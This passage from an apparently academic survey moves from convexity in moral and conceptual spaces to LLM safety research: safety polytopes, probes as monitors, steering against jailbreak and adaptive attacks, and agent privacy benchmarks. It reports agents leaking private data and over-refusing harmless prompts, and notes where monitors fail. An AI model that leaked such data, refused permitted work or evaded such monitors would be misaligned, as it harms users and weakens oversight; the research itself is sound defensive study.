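Peterson and a colleague suggest handling borderline cases by redrawing the map for different choices of one paradigm case per principle, and counting how often a case falls under each principle. The cases that a principle governs on every map form a convex set, because an intersection of convex regions is convex. This set may be empty, as it is for fairness in this example. The cases that the principle governs on at least one map are again a union of convex regions, which may not be convex.

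### A survey of engineering students

The two researchers tested the idea on students in an engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University. They kept 392 of the 475 students who completed the survey, excluding those who failed an attention check, did not understand the instructions or admitted to making too little effort. Each student read ten cases of 100 to 200 words, two for each principle, and rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs on a seven-point scale. The students also chose which principle to apply to each case, with "none" as an option. One group of 173 chose principles first, while the other 219 rated similarity before seeing the list of principles.

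The researchers averaged the ratings and used multidimensional scaling, which arranges the cases so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is called stress, and lower stress means a better fit. The stress cutoff used below is three standard deviations less than the average stress for random ratings.

| Ratings | Stress in two dimensions | Stress in three dimensions |
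|---|---|---|
| Students who chose principles first | 0.155 | 0.088 |
| Students who rated similarity first | 0.167 | 0.088 |
| Random ratings, on average | 0.235 | 0.140 |
| Cutoff | 0.174 | 0.092 |

All four maps passed, some narrowly. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle were close together, even for students who had not yet seen the principles. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases were mixed together. The structure came mostly from the pairs. When the researchers kept only one case per principle, most of the 32 possible sets of ratings were indistinguishable from shuffled ones. The maps are therefore better evidence that certain cases resemble each other than that the five principles have a fixed arrangement.

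The average ratings were very repeatable, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1, but individual students agreed much less. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.29 in the first group and 0.23 in the second, and only 9% of students assigned the intended principle to all ten cases. These findings are compatible because, if people's ratings have an average correlation of r, the average of n people's ratings has an expected reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is about 0.99 for both groups. So another large group of similar students would probably produce the same average map. Small groups might not, since 30% to 50% of the maps from samples of 20 failed at least one statistical test.

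Some of the disagreement may be about how much each dimension matters. The researchers let each student stretch or shrink the dimensions of a shared map, and found no student whose ratings were unrelated to the map. Stretching a dimension keeps convex regions convex, but it can change which paradigm case is nearest to a given case. Two students could therefore share a map and still apply different principles to the same case.

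### What can ten cases show?

Ten cases can show clustering, but they hardly test convexity. A test would need people's judgments about new cases that lie between two cases under the same principle. Tětková and colleagues ran a similar test on neural networks by classifying points between known examples. The survey had only two cases per principle, so each principle's convex hull is a line segment, and five segments in three dimensions almost never touch. The students could have paired the ten cases in almost any way and the result would still have been compatible with convex regions.

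Igor Douven ran a stricter test with vessels of different shapes. For each participant, he took the convex hull of the vessels they called bowls and checked whether it contained any they did not call bowls. It rarely did. The same test would work for moral principles if people judged enough cases.

Even a convex region would only show which principle applies to a case, not which acts are acceptable. Suppose the cost–benefit principle governs two similar decisions about building a dam. In the first, building the dam has a net benefit of 10 and not building it has a net benefit of 9. In the second, the numbers are reversed. The principle requires building the dam in the first case and forbids it in the second, so a machine that has found the right principle still has to work out which act the principle requires.

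### Similar in what respect?

Shrader-Frechette objects that people cannot rate moral similarity without knowing which respect matters. One person may compare the risk of catastrophe in two cases while another compares their fairness, so the average would combine answers to different questions. Lokhorst (2018) makes the same objection in the review *Martin Peterson*. Peterson doubts that people would be more accurate if researchers chose the dimensions in advance. He prefers to interpret the dimensions after making the map, and he identified those in his own map roughly as freedom, uncertainty and time. The student survey gives him some support, since answers to completely unrelated questions would be unlikely to cluster so repeatably. But the survey also showed large individual differences, as his critics expected, and the average map may not match anyone's judgments.

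Shrader-Frechette also argues that Peterson's short case descriptions steer people toward one principle. His case about greenhouse gases covers only sustainability. It leaves out that poorer countries have emitted the least but will suffer the most harm, a fact that might have led some people to choose fairness. The student survey has a similar weakness, because the researchers wrote or selected each case to represent one principle. They did give paired cases different subjects, such as internet censorship in China and fracking in the United States for the two autonomy cases. Still, adding a relevant fact can move a case across a boundary, so a machine would need to identify which facts matter before placing the case on the map.

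Lokhorst asks why there are five principles, and why these five. Four or six would divide the space just as well, so the geometry doesn't determine the choice. The choice affects the verdicts, because each new paradigm case shrinks the neighboring regions. Students in the survey chose "none" only 3% to 4% of the time, but the cases had been picked to fit the list. Peterson and his colleague accept that someone might prefer to merge autonomy with fairness, or to add other principles.

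Shea doubts that a machine could apply the method as an algorithm. Peterson wanted to avoid weighing principles against each other, but people have to make similar judgments when they disagree about which paradigm case is closest or what a principle means. Shrader-Frechette points out that the precautionary principle requires "reasonable" measures, which people could interpret in contradictory ways. Most people could also be wrong. Peterson and his colleague recommend using the average ratings to judge new cases only if people's similarity judgments are reasonably accurate, and the survey could not test that.

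### Do concepts have to be convex?

Hernández-Conde argues that none of Gärdenfors's reasons for convexity makes it compulsory. Straight-line distance suits dimensions that people perceive together, such as hue and brightness. When people judge dimensions separately, psychologists usually get a better fit with city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension. Under city-block distance, the region of points closest to a given prototype may not be convex. For example, if the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (6, 4), the points (4, 0) and (0, 8) are both closer to the first prototype, but their midpoint, (2, 4), is closer to the second.

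| Case | Distance to (0, 0) | Distance to (6, 4) | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 6 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 8) | 8 | 10 | (0, 0) |
| Midpoint (2, 4) | 6 | 4 | (6, 4) |

It is not obvious which distance measure suits moral cases. The size of a harm and whether people consented to it seem more like separate dimensions than hue and brightness do.

Hernández-Conde shows that prototypes do guarantee a weaker property under both kinds of distance. A set is star-shaped if it contains some center from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. A five-pointed star has this property but is not convex, because the line between two neighboring tips leaves it. To see why nearest-prototype regions are star-shaped, suppose that p is the nearest prototype to a case x, and that a lies on the segment from x to p. For any other prototype q, the triangle inequality gives

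d(a, q) ≥ d(x, q) − d(x, a) ≥ d(x, p) − d(x, a) = d(a, p).

So p is also the nearest prototype to a. If a principle has one paradigm case and a star-shaped region around it, a designer can extend the principle to any case between the paradigm and a case it governs, but not necessarily to every case between two ordinary cases it governs.

The weights that Hernández-Conde suggests can break even this weaker property. In the earlier example, the cost–benefit principle governs its paradigm case at (0, 0) and a case at (10, 0), but a case between them, at (4, 0), falls under autonomy. He acknowledges that weighted regions can contain holes or split into pieces, and he does not argue that regions must be star-shaped.

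He also gives everyday examples. Apples can be red or green but not orange, which lies between the two. Swans can be black or white, but not the colors in between. Gärdenfors replies in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* that color does not define a swan. European explorers in Australia recognized black swans as swans because they resembled the swans they knew in other respects.

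Gärdenfors says that he offers convexity as a prediction that experiments could refute, and that he never claimed concepts must be convex. He regards the long list of possible exceptions as a sign of how much the theory predicts. He agrees that prototypes alone imply only star-shaped regions, and that other distance measures or weights can produce non-convex ones, but he knows of no psychological data that support the proposed weights. The published version of his reply, *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces* (2019), calls convexity an empirically testable law. This is a reasonable defense of a scientific theory, but a designer who wants to guarantee how a machine will treat untested moral cases needs evidence about moral cases, which the theory does not yet provide.

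The evidence that concepts are convex is strongest for simple perceptual concepts. Jäger found that color terms in many languages cover almost perfectly convex regions. Concepts that combine several kinds of features are harder to represent as convex regions, as Bechberger and Kühnberger showed with the concept "child" in a space of age and height. Under city-block distance, a point is between two cases if it lies in the rectangle with those cases at opposite corners. If a two-year-old who is 85 centimeters tall and a twelve-year-old who is 150 centimeters tall are both children, a convex concept must also include a two-year-old who is 150 centimeters tall, and so it loses the connection between age and height. Moral principles also combine many features, some of which change the importance of others.

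In *Conceptual spaces*, Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) accept that convexity helps explain which concepts people find easy to use, but they deny that it shows which concepts match the real world. The concept of an orc would probably pass a convexity test as well as the concept of a tiger. Likewise, the moral principle "Put your own group first" might have a clear paradigm case and a convex region, and be easy to learn, without being right.

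In 2023 Peterson and Gärdenfors proposed two numerical measures of how well an AI system's values match people's, based on representing values and norms as regions in similarity spaces. Comparing regions could reveal, for example, that a system treats a case as a matter of costs and benefits when people treat it as a matter of autonomy. But if the regions only show which principle applies, the comparison would miss a system that always picks the same principle as people but misjudges what that principle requires.

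## A polytope of safe hidden states in language models

Peterson needed people's ratings to build his map of cases, but a language model builds its own map as it reads. At each layer it represents the text so far as a hidden state, a vector of a few thousand numbers, and safe and harmful texts tend to occupy different parts of that space. Xin Chen, Yarden As and Andreas Krause use this in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. Their method, Safety Polytope (SaP), treats the safe hidden states as a polytope and moves any state outside it back in while the model is writing. Blending here means averaging two hidden states number by number, and SaP in its simplest form assumes that a state halfway between two safe ones is also safe.

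### A linear probe has one facet

A linear probe flags a hidden state h as unsafe if w·h > b, for learned weights w and a threshold b. The states it accepts form a half-space, so a linear probe is the one-facet case of SaP's model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of two image-recognition networks. Developers now also use probes as safety monitors, which add very little computation because the language model already computes its hidden states. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes often detect problems such as deceptive intent earlier than classifiers that read the text.

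A probe can also learn the wrong thing. Some probes trained to tell true statements from false ones failed on negated statements, which suggests that they had learned something that only correlated with truth. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. Probes trained on a base model were about as accurate on its successors, although the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by up to 35 degrees. The cosine of 35° is 0.82, so the old direction still captures most of a difference along the new one. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

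A single facet also has to cover every kind of harm with one weighted sum, and it cannot represent some rules that depend on context. With more facets, a designer can bound the safe region on several sides. For example, one facet might exclude states that lead to threats, and another might exclude states that lead to privacy violations.

### How SaP learns its facets

SaP first passes the hidden state through a "concept encoder", f = ReLU(Wh + c), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. For the two larger models studied, the encoder turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features. Training penalizes large feature values, which keeps most features at zero for any one text and encourages each feature to respond to fewer topics. The state counts as safe if φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for every facet k from 1 to K.

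The weights φₖ and thresholds ξₖ come from examples labeled safe or unsafe. A safe example adds

Σₖ max(0, κ + φₖ·f − ξₖ)

to the training loss, and an unsafe one adds

max(0, κ − φ_z·f + ξ_z),

where z is a facet that the algorithm assigns to that example. A safe example therefore has to satisfy every facet with a margin of κ to spare, while an unsafe one only has to break its assigned facet by that margin. Suppose there are two facets and κ is 1. A safe state that is 3 inside the first facet and 0.5 inside the second adds 0.5 to the loss. An unsafe state that is 3 inside the first and 2 outside the second adds nothing if its assigned facet is the second, but 4 if it is the first.

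The algorithm first assigns each unsafe example to the facet it violates most. It then randomly reassigns some examples to other facets they violate, so that one facet does not account for all the unsafe examples. Chen and colleagues still found that many facets rarely became active.

For the tests against attacks, the researchers gave the hidden state at every word the label of the whole response, so the states at the harmless opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe. This may help the facets detect harm early, but it also gives some similar states opposite labels.

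CoCoRL, the method of Lindner and colleagues, would instead compute the convex hull of the safe examples. That is impractical here because the usual algorithm's running time grows as the number of examples raised to half the number of dimensions, which is 2,048 for 4,096 dimensions. SaP uses a classifier instead of the hull, so it loses the guarantee that every point inside the boundary is a blend of safe examples. Its facets can lie anywhere between the safe examples and the unsafe ones.

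### Moving a state back inside

If a hidden state breaks a facet, SaP looks for the closest state that breaks none, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. Suppose there is no encoder, the hidden state has only two coordinates, and the single facet is 3u + 4v ≤ 7. The state (2, 1) gives 10, which is 3 over the limit. Lowering v alone by 0.75 fixes this, but u alone would have to drop by 1, so SaP moves the state to (2, 0.25). The model then computes its remaining layers from the edited state and chooses the next word, after which SaP checks the new hidden state.

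There is no such simple formula with the encoder, so SaP takes 100 steps of gradient descent on a loss that combines the distance from the original state with a penalty for violating facet constraints. The resulting state can still be outside the polytope if the penalty is too weak to outweigh the distance.

### Does the proof for policies apply to hidden states?

Chen and colleagues motivate the polytope with constrained reinforcement learning. They treat a language model as a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. They cite Lindner and colleagues' lemma that the feature expectations of safe policies form a convex set, and propose a similar polytope for hidden states.

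The lemma does not justify that step because it concerns a policy's expected totals, while a hidden state belongs to one moment in one response. It did not apply to a robot's positions for the same reason. If a coin toss chooses between two models, the response comes from one of them and is never computed from the average of their hidden states.

A label could instead record whether the expected future cost from a given text is within the limit, as Chen and colleagues suggest. But the expected cost can depend on the hidden state in any way. For example, if the hidden state were a single number, the expected cost could be 0 at −1 and 1 but 5 at 0. With a limit of 1, the states −1 and 1 would be safe but 0 would not, so the set of safe states would not be convex, although the set of safe policies would still be convex in its own coordinates.

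The other argument for the polytope is the linear representation hypothesis, that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's hidden states. If each kind of harm has its own direction, and moving further along it is always worse, then the states safe from one harm form a half-space, and the states safe from every harm form a polytope. This is a better reason than the lemma, but the hypothesis is empirical, and harm may not always increase along a direction. Convexity here is a modeling choice, so the case for it depends on how well the polytope model works.

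### Convex features, non-convex hidden states

SaP's region is a polytope in the space of the concept encoder's features, but it need not be a polytope in the space of hidden states. Suppose the hidden state is again a single number h, and the encoder computes two features, f₁ = ReLU(h) and f₂ = ReLU(−h), which sum to the absolute value of h. The facet −f₁ − f₂ ≤ −1 requires that sum to be at least 1, so it permits h ≤ −1 and h ≥ 1 but excludes the values between them.

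In feature space, the permitted region is a half-space. The states −1 and 1 have features (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the midpoint of those features, (1/2, 1/2), lies in the region. But no hidden state has those midpoint features, because at least one of the two features is always zero. The state halfway between −1 and 1 is h = 0, which has features (0, 0) and lies outside the region.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also notes that the geometry of a nonlinear probe applies to its features, not directly to the hidden states. In its experiments, training language models against different probes gave similar trade-offs between harmlessness and usefulness.

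A designer who wants a convex region of hidden states can require every facet weight to be non-negative. Each feature is a convex function of h, so a sum of features with non-negative weights is also convex, and the points where that sum stays below a threshold form a convex set. SaP allows negative weights, so with enough features even a single facet could approximate almost any region, since a network with one layer of ReLU features can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. We can therefore infer little from the word "polytope" about the shape of the safe set in the model's own coordinates.

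### Harmful responses before and after

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three small open models with nine attack methods, which generate prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. For each model, they trained the facets on responses to three of the methods and tested them on all nine. They also trained an unconstrained neural network of about the same size to classify hidden states, and steered with it in the same way. The harm figures below are averages over the nine methods. Classification accuracy is the share of hidden states a classifier labeled correctly.

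| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, no defense | 12.9% | 55.8% | 27.6% |
| Harmful responses, SaP | 0.3% | 3.3% | 11.8% |
| Harmful responses, unconstrained network | 5.1% | 40.5% | 16.4% |
| Classification accuracy, SaP | 91.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Classification accuracy, unconstrained network | 97.3% | 92.9% | 87.6% |

SaP changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, by at most 0.1 percentage points. The average attack success rate for Qwen2-1.5B includes one method that adapts its prompts to the model and succeeded every time, with or without SaP. For the other eight methods, SaP reduced the rate from 18.5% to 0.8%.

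Two other results make SaP look less precise. Under many attacks, steering made Ministral-8B write incoherent text, which is harmless but useless. When Chen and colleagues instead made the model answer "Sorry" whenever a state fell outside the polytope, its exam accuracy dropped from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to chance, so the polytope must have flagged many harmless exam questions. Steering kept the accuracy at 63.3%, presumably because it moved those states too little to change the answers.

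### Why did the better classifier steer worse?

The unconstrained network classified hidden states more accurately than SaP on all three models, but it prevented far fewer harmful responses. Chen and colleagues conclude that steering needs a good geometric model of the hidden states as well as an accurate classifier. One plausible reason is that classification accuracy is measured only on states the model produces without steering. Steering moves the state to new points, which the network may label "safe" even though the text that follows is still harmful.

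That comparison does not show that convexity helps. Both classifiers are nonlinear functions of the hidden state, so neither has to define a convex region of hidden states. They also had different training losses, and only SaP's required a margin.

Removing the concept encoder gives a better test of convexity, because the facets then apply directly to the hidden states, which makes the safe region a polytope. Chen and colleagues tried this with seven of the attack methods. The averages below are for harmful responses.

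| Model | No defense | Facets on hidden states | Facets on encoded features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.8% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 47.9% | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The convex region worked as well as the encoded one on Qwen2-1.5B but was nearly useless on the two larger models. This could mean that the set of safe states in those models is not close to convex. It could also be a tuning problem. On those two models, the five training runs without the encoder all gave the same rates, and the runs would probably have differed if steering had changed much.

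Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *BarrierSteer* that flexible networks can steer well after all. Their method trains a network b(h) to be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. It then adjusts how the model's hidden state changes from one token to the next, as little as possible, so that b rises by at least α times its shortfall below zero. With α = 0.01, the paper's main setting, a state with a score of −2 has to gain about 0.02 in one step. A formula gives the adjustment directly, so steering took 2.4 milliseconds per token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 for SaP.

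Tran and colleagues tested both methods on kinds of harmful behavior absent from training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, first averaged over nine standard attack methods and then for one that adapts to the defense.

| Model | Standard: none | Standard: SaP | Standard: BarrierSteer | Adaptive: none | Adaptive: SaP | Adaptive: BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 53.0% |
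| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 63.3% | 24.8% |

SaP did much worse here on Ministral-8B than in its own paper, perhaps because the harmful behaviors were new. Both methods had little effect on exam accuracy, but each cut Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on a test of school mathematics from 24.9% to about 13%. Steering Qwen2-1.5B more strongly, by raising α to 1, cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.7% but raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts in a test of overcaution from 29% to 77%.

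Tran and colleagues attribute the improvement to their nonlinear boundaries. They describe SaP as limited to linear boundaries, but SaP's boundaries are linear only in its features. Their most useful evidence about convexity comes from a separate experiment. They trained one classifier for each of 14 categories of harm and required the hidden state to satisfy all of them. Without steering, 22.8% of Qwen2-1.5B's responses were harmful. Steering with 14 linear probes, which together define a convex region of hidden states, lowered the rate to 2.9%, and steering with nonlinear networks lowered it to 0.9%. So for this small model, a convex region prevented most harmful responses, but a more flexible region prevented about two-thirds of the rest.

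### How many facets does a safe region need?

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of facets. Against attacks, Llama2-7B needed 20 facets to bring harmful responses below 0.1%, while the other two models improved up to about 30 facets. They tested classification on BeaverTails, a large set of questions and answers labeled for 14 categories of harm. Average accuracy for Ministral-8B rose from 76.8% with one facet to 82.5% with 40.

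The facets specialized to some extent, even though training did not use the category labels. For example, one responded strongly to mentions of kidnapping and another to bullying. A person inspecting a flagged response can therefore get a rough idea of what is wrong with it, which is harder with a single probe. Without the encoder, single facets were more likely to respond to many categories.

The benefit for classification is less clear. In a test on all the categories together, the chosen polytope beat a single facet by only 0.8 to 2 percentage points, depending on the model. For drug abuse and financial crime, one facet was the best choice for both larger models. The results by category may also be unreliable, because the printed accuracy and standard deviation for 8 of the 14 categories are identical for Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B, which looks like a copying error.

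Uehara, Imai and colleagues argue in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) that most of the facets are redundant. They replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few active features. They grouped the features of unsafe examples into clusters and started with one facet pointing toward each cluster. For Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and larger model than Qwen2-1.5B, this procedure produced two facets in 12 of the 14 categories. Accuracy in those 12 ranged from 94.9% to 99.0%.

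Two facets are therefore enough for good classification on this model, but the result does not show that two are better than one. The procedure chose the number of clusters using a score that compares distances within and between clusters. This score is undefined for a single cluster, so two was the smallest number the procedure could return.

The simpler model also lost some accuracy on Qwen2-1.5B, where trying many different numbers of randomly initialized facets gave higher accuracy than the autoencoder in 9 of the 14 categories. The largest gap was for child abuse, where accuracy was 93.1% with five randomly initialized facets and 83.3% with two from the autoencoder. This fits earlier evaluations cited in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), in which features from sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear methods.

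High accuracy on BeaverTails may not carry over to other prompts. On a moderation benchmark of 482 prompts, adding the polytope to Qwen2-1.5B raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### Cones of unsafe features

Uehara and colleagues also tried replacing flat facets with cones, in case unsafe texts spread out from a common origin. A cone has an apex, an axis and a half-angle α. A feature vector is unsafe if the line from the apex to it makes an angle of less than α with the axis. When α is 90°, the cone is a half-space and its boundary is a flat facet.

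Under this definition, the space outside a narrower cone is not convex. Suppose there are two features, the apex is at (0, 0), the axis points to the right and α is 45°. A point (x, y) is then unsafe if x is greater than the absolute value of y. The points (1, 2) and (1, −2) are safe, but their midpoint (1, 0) is on the axis and unsafe. A designer who uses such a cone therefore no longer assumes that blends of safe features are safe, but does assume that blends of unsafe features are unsafe, because the cone itself is convex.

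In a single model with 36 constraints covering all 14 categories of harm, cones classified 95.6% of test examples correctly and flat facets 94.0%. Cones did better in every category. Flat facets missed 5.2% of unsafe examples, fewer than any other shape, but wrongly flagged 6.8% of safe ones.

This does not settle which shape fits better. The method rescales every cone's axis to length one, but the flat facets' weight vectors ranged in length from 4.9 to 17.3. Some facets therefore had more influence than others, and Uehara and colleagues attribute the flat facets' lower accuracy to this difference. Nine of the 36 cones also widened to 90°, which made them flat facets.

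When each category had its own model, the advantage disappeared. Of the 12 categories with results for both shapes from the same kind of starting point, cones did better than flat facets in five, worse in five and the same in two. The difference exceeded half a percentage point only for child abuse, where cones scored 97.4% and flat facets 95.7%. None of these experiments tested steering, so it is unknown whether cones would prevent more harmful responses.

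### Measuring convexity inside networks

In SaP and its successors, researchers choose a shape and then check how well it works. Tětková and colleagues instead measured how convex a network's existing categories are. For one of their measures, described earlier, they placed ten points on the straight line between two hidden states of the same class and counted how many kept that class.

The other measure allows for curved regions. It connects each hidden state to its ten nearest neighbors and finds the shortest path along these connections between two members of a class. The score is the share of states along the path that belong to the class. A crescent of closely spaced points can score well because the path can follow the curve where a straight line would leave it. Two separate clusters can score poorly even if a single half-space contains both.

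The networks covered five kinds of data. Tětková and colleagues first trained only a linear classifier on top of each pretrained network, then fine-tuned the network itself for the task. The last column gives the approximate path score for random labels.

| Task | Classes | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Path score with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in images | 1,000 | 46.8% | 83.6% | 0.1% |
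| Spoken digits | 10 | 64% | 99.9% | 10% |
| Movement from wrist sensors | 4 | 72.2% | 77.0% | 25% |
| Topics of newsgroup posts | 20 | 60% | 68.9% | 5% |
| Types of blood cell | 8 | 85.3% | 93.5% | 12.5% |

Path scores were well above the random level in all five cases, and both measures generally rose with fine-tuning. At the last layer, the pretrained image network had a straight-line score of 100% even though it gave the wrong answer more than half the time.

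As noted earlier, this is because the final classifier compares linear scores. It gives class k the score aₖ(h) = wₖ·h + bₖ and chooses the class with the highest score. (The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, keeps them in the same order.) Class k beats class j when

(wₖ − wⱼ)·h > bⱼ − bₖ,

which is one linear inequality in h. With 1,000 classes, the region for each class is the intersection of 999 half-spaces, so it is convex.

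Path scores at the last layer were sometimes well below 100%, which suggests that some classes consisted of separate clusters inside one convex region. At earlier layers, neither measure has a guaranteed value, so high scores there are informative about the network. But they predict little about performance after fine-tuning, since the correlation of 0.24 mentioned earlier accounts for only about 6% of the variation between classes.

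*Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) reports the same main findings from the version published in *Nature Communications*. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), found that convexity also correlates with how well image networks match human behavior.

None of the five tasks involved safety, and none of the networks generated text. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes a small test on a language model. Researchers replaced a word in the prompt with points on the line between the model's input vectors for "apples" and "bananas", then asked the model whether the result was a fruit. It always answered yes, although no known word corresponds to the points in between. The model's category of fruit was convex along that line, but nobody can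 check whether the answers were right, because there is no such fruit. A hidden state halfway between two safe ones may also match no real text, but a developer can still run the rest of the model from that midpoint and have people judge what it writes.

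## Permissions that depend on context

The checks in the last section looked for harmful content, but whether content is acceptable often depends on who receives it. A hospital's AI assistant should send a patient's record to the surgeon treating her but refuse to send it to a marketing company. Representing such a rule requires each point to describe a whole case, with some features for the request and others for the response. A blend is then the feature-by-feature average of two cases, and the convexity question is whether a case between two acceptable ones is also acceptable.

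### Contextual integrity

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that each social setting has its own norms about what information people may gather and how they may pass it on, and that information flows properly when it follows those norms. The theory doesn't divide information into public and private, so it can explain why surveillance on a public street may violate privacy.

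A norm in this theory has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, or the terms on which the information passes (with consent, in confidence, for money). *Privacy*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, points out that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. Only the recipient and the terms differ between the two cases, so a "sensitivity score" for the records alone could not distinguish them.

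Even *The danger of contextual integrity*, which criticizes the theory, calls it perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

### Testing people and models with the same requests

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much context changes people's judgments of safety. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page on it, the test uses 450 harmful-looking requests from SORRY-Bench, an earlier benchmark. Each request appears in two contexts, one where answering should be safe and one where it should not, for a total of 900 items. The contexts specify contextual-integrity parameters, such as who is asking. About 21 people judged each item. Sun and colleagues chose this number with a power analysis, which estimates how many judges are needed to detect a real difference.

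Context had a large effect on people's judgments (p < 0.0001). The one deliberate exception is requests about crimes against children, which the benchmark labels unsafe in every context.

Seven language models then judged the same items. Each judgment was a direct answer, a score from 1 to 10, or an answer read from the probabilities the model assigned to words.

| Model | Agreement with the human majority |
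|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 83.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (based on Llama 3 70B) | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% |

A judge that ignored context would give the same answer to both versions of a request, so it would be right half the time wherever the human verdict changed. The models did much better than half overall, so they probably used the context. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models disagreed with people especially in safe contexts, where people saw no harm in answering. But the best and worst models in the table are both commercial, so this finding does not apply equally to all commercial models.

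These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) finds that language models used as safety judges have trouble adapting when the definition of safety changes.

The recipient can also matter when no private information is involved. *Safe for Whom?* examined financial and health advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When evaluators learned that the user was highly vulnerable, their rating of the same advice fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

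### What agents disclose

Judging a described case is easier than noticing the context during a task. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents that read a user's messages, calendar, shopping list and other files and then write to someone on the user's behalf. In one example, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, but the open shopping list also contains personal items.

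Each of the 117 scenarios specifies items the message must include and items it must leave out. The agent succeeds at the task if it includes every required item and leaks if it includes any forbidden item, so it can do both at once.

| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
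| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.1% | 60.7% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 64.1% | 82.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 68.8% | 67.9% | not given |

Twelve agents leaked information in more than half the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what the recipient needed but also leaked the most, while Claude Opus 4.7 did fairly well on both. *CI-Work*, a test of agents in simulated companies, also found that agents better at their tasks often violated privacy norms more.

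Refusing can make an agent look more discreet than it is. One agent in Goel and Gurevych's test leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9% of them, so it leaked in 32.4% of the scenarios it attempted.

The leak rates give some evidence about which agents are more careful, but they do not estimate how often these agents leak in everyday use, because Goel and Gurevych used a search algorithm to find scenarios in which other models disclosed too much. Three simple interventions reduced leaks among attempted tasks by 33 to 36 percentage points and helped the agents include the required items, which means much of the leaking was avoidable.

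### Two facets for one permission

Suppose every requester in the hospital example is either authorized or not. Let a be +1 for an authorized requester and −1 for anyone else. Let r be +1 if the assistant releases the record and −1 if it withholds it. Releasing a record to an unauthorized requester is unacceptable, and so is withholding one from an authorized requester such as the treating surgeon, so an act is acceptable exactly when a = r.

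| Requester | Response | (a, r) | r − a | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | release | (1, 1) | 0 | yes |
| Authorized | withhold | (1, −1) | −2 | no |
| Not authorized | release | (−1, 1) | 2 | no |
| Not authorized | withhold | (−1, −1) | 0 | yes |

No single half-space contains both acceptable acts and neither unacceptable one. The midpoint of the two acceptable acts is (0, 0). A half-space that contains both must contain this midpoint as well. But (0, 0) is also the midpoint of the two unacceptable acts, and a half-space that excludes both must exclude their midpoint. (The equal averages will matter again for methods that erase a concept from a model.)

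Two facets are enough to exclude both unacceptable corners. The inequality r − a ≤ 1 excludes releasing the record to an unauthorized person, and a − r ≤ 1 excludes withholding it from an authorized one. The diagonal strip between them contains the two acceptable corners. With only one facet, a designer has to choose between a system that may leak the record and one that may refuse everybody.

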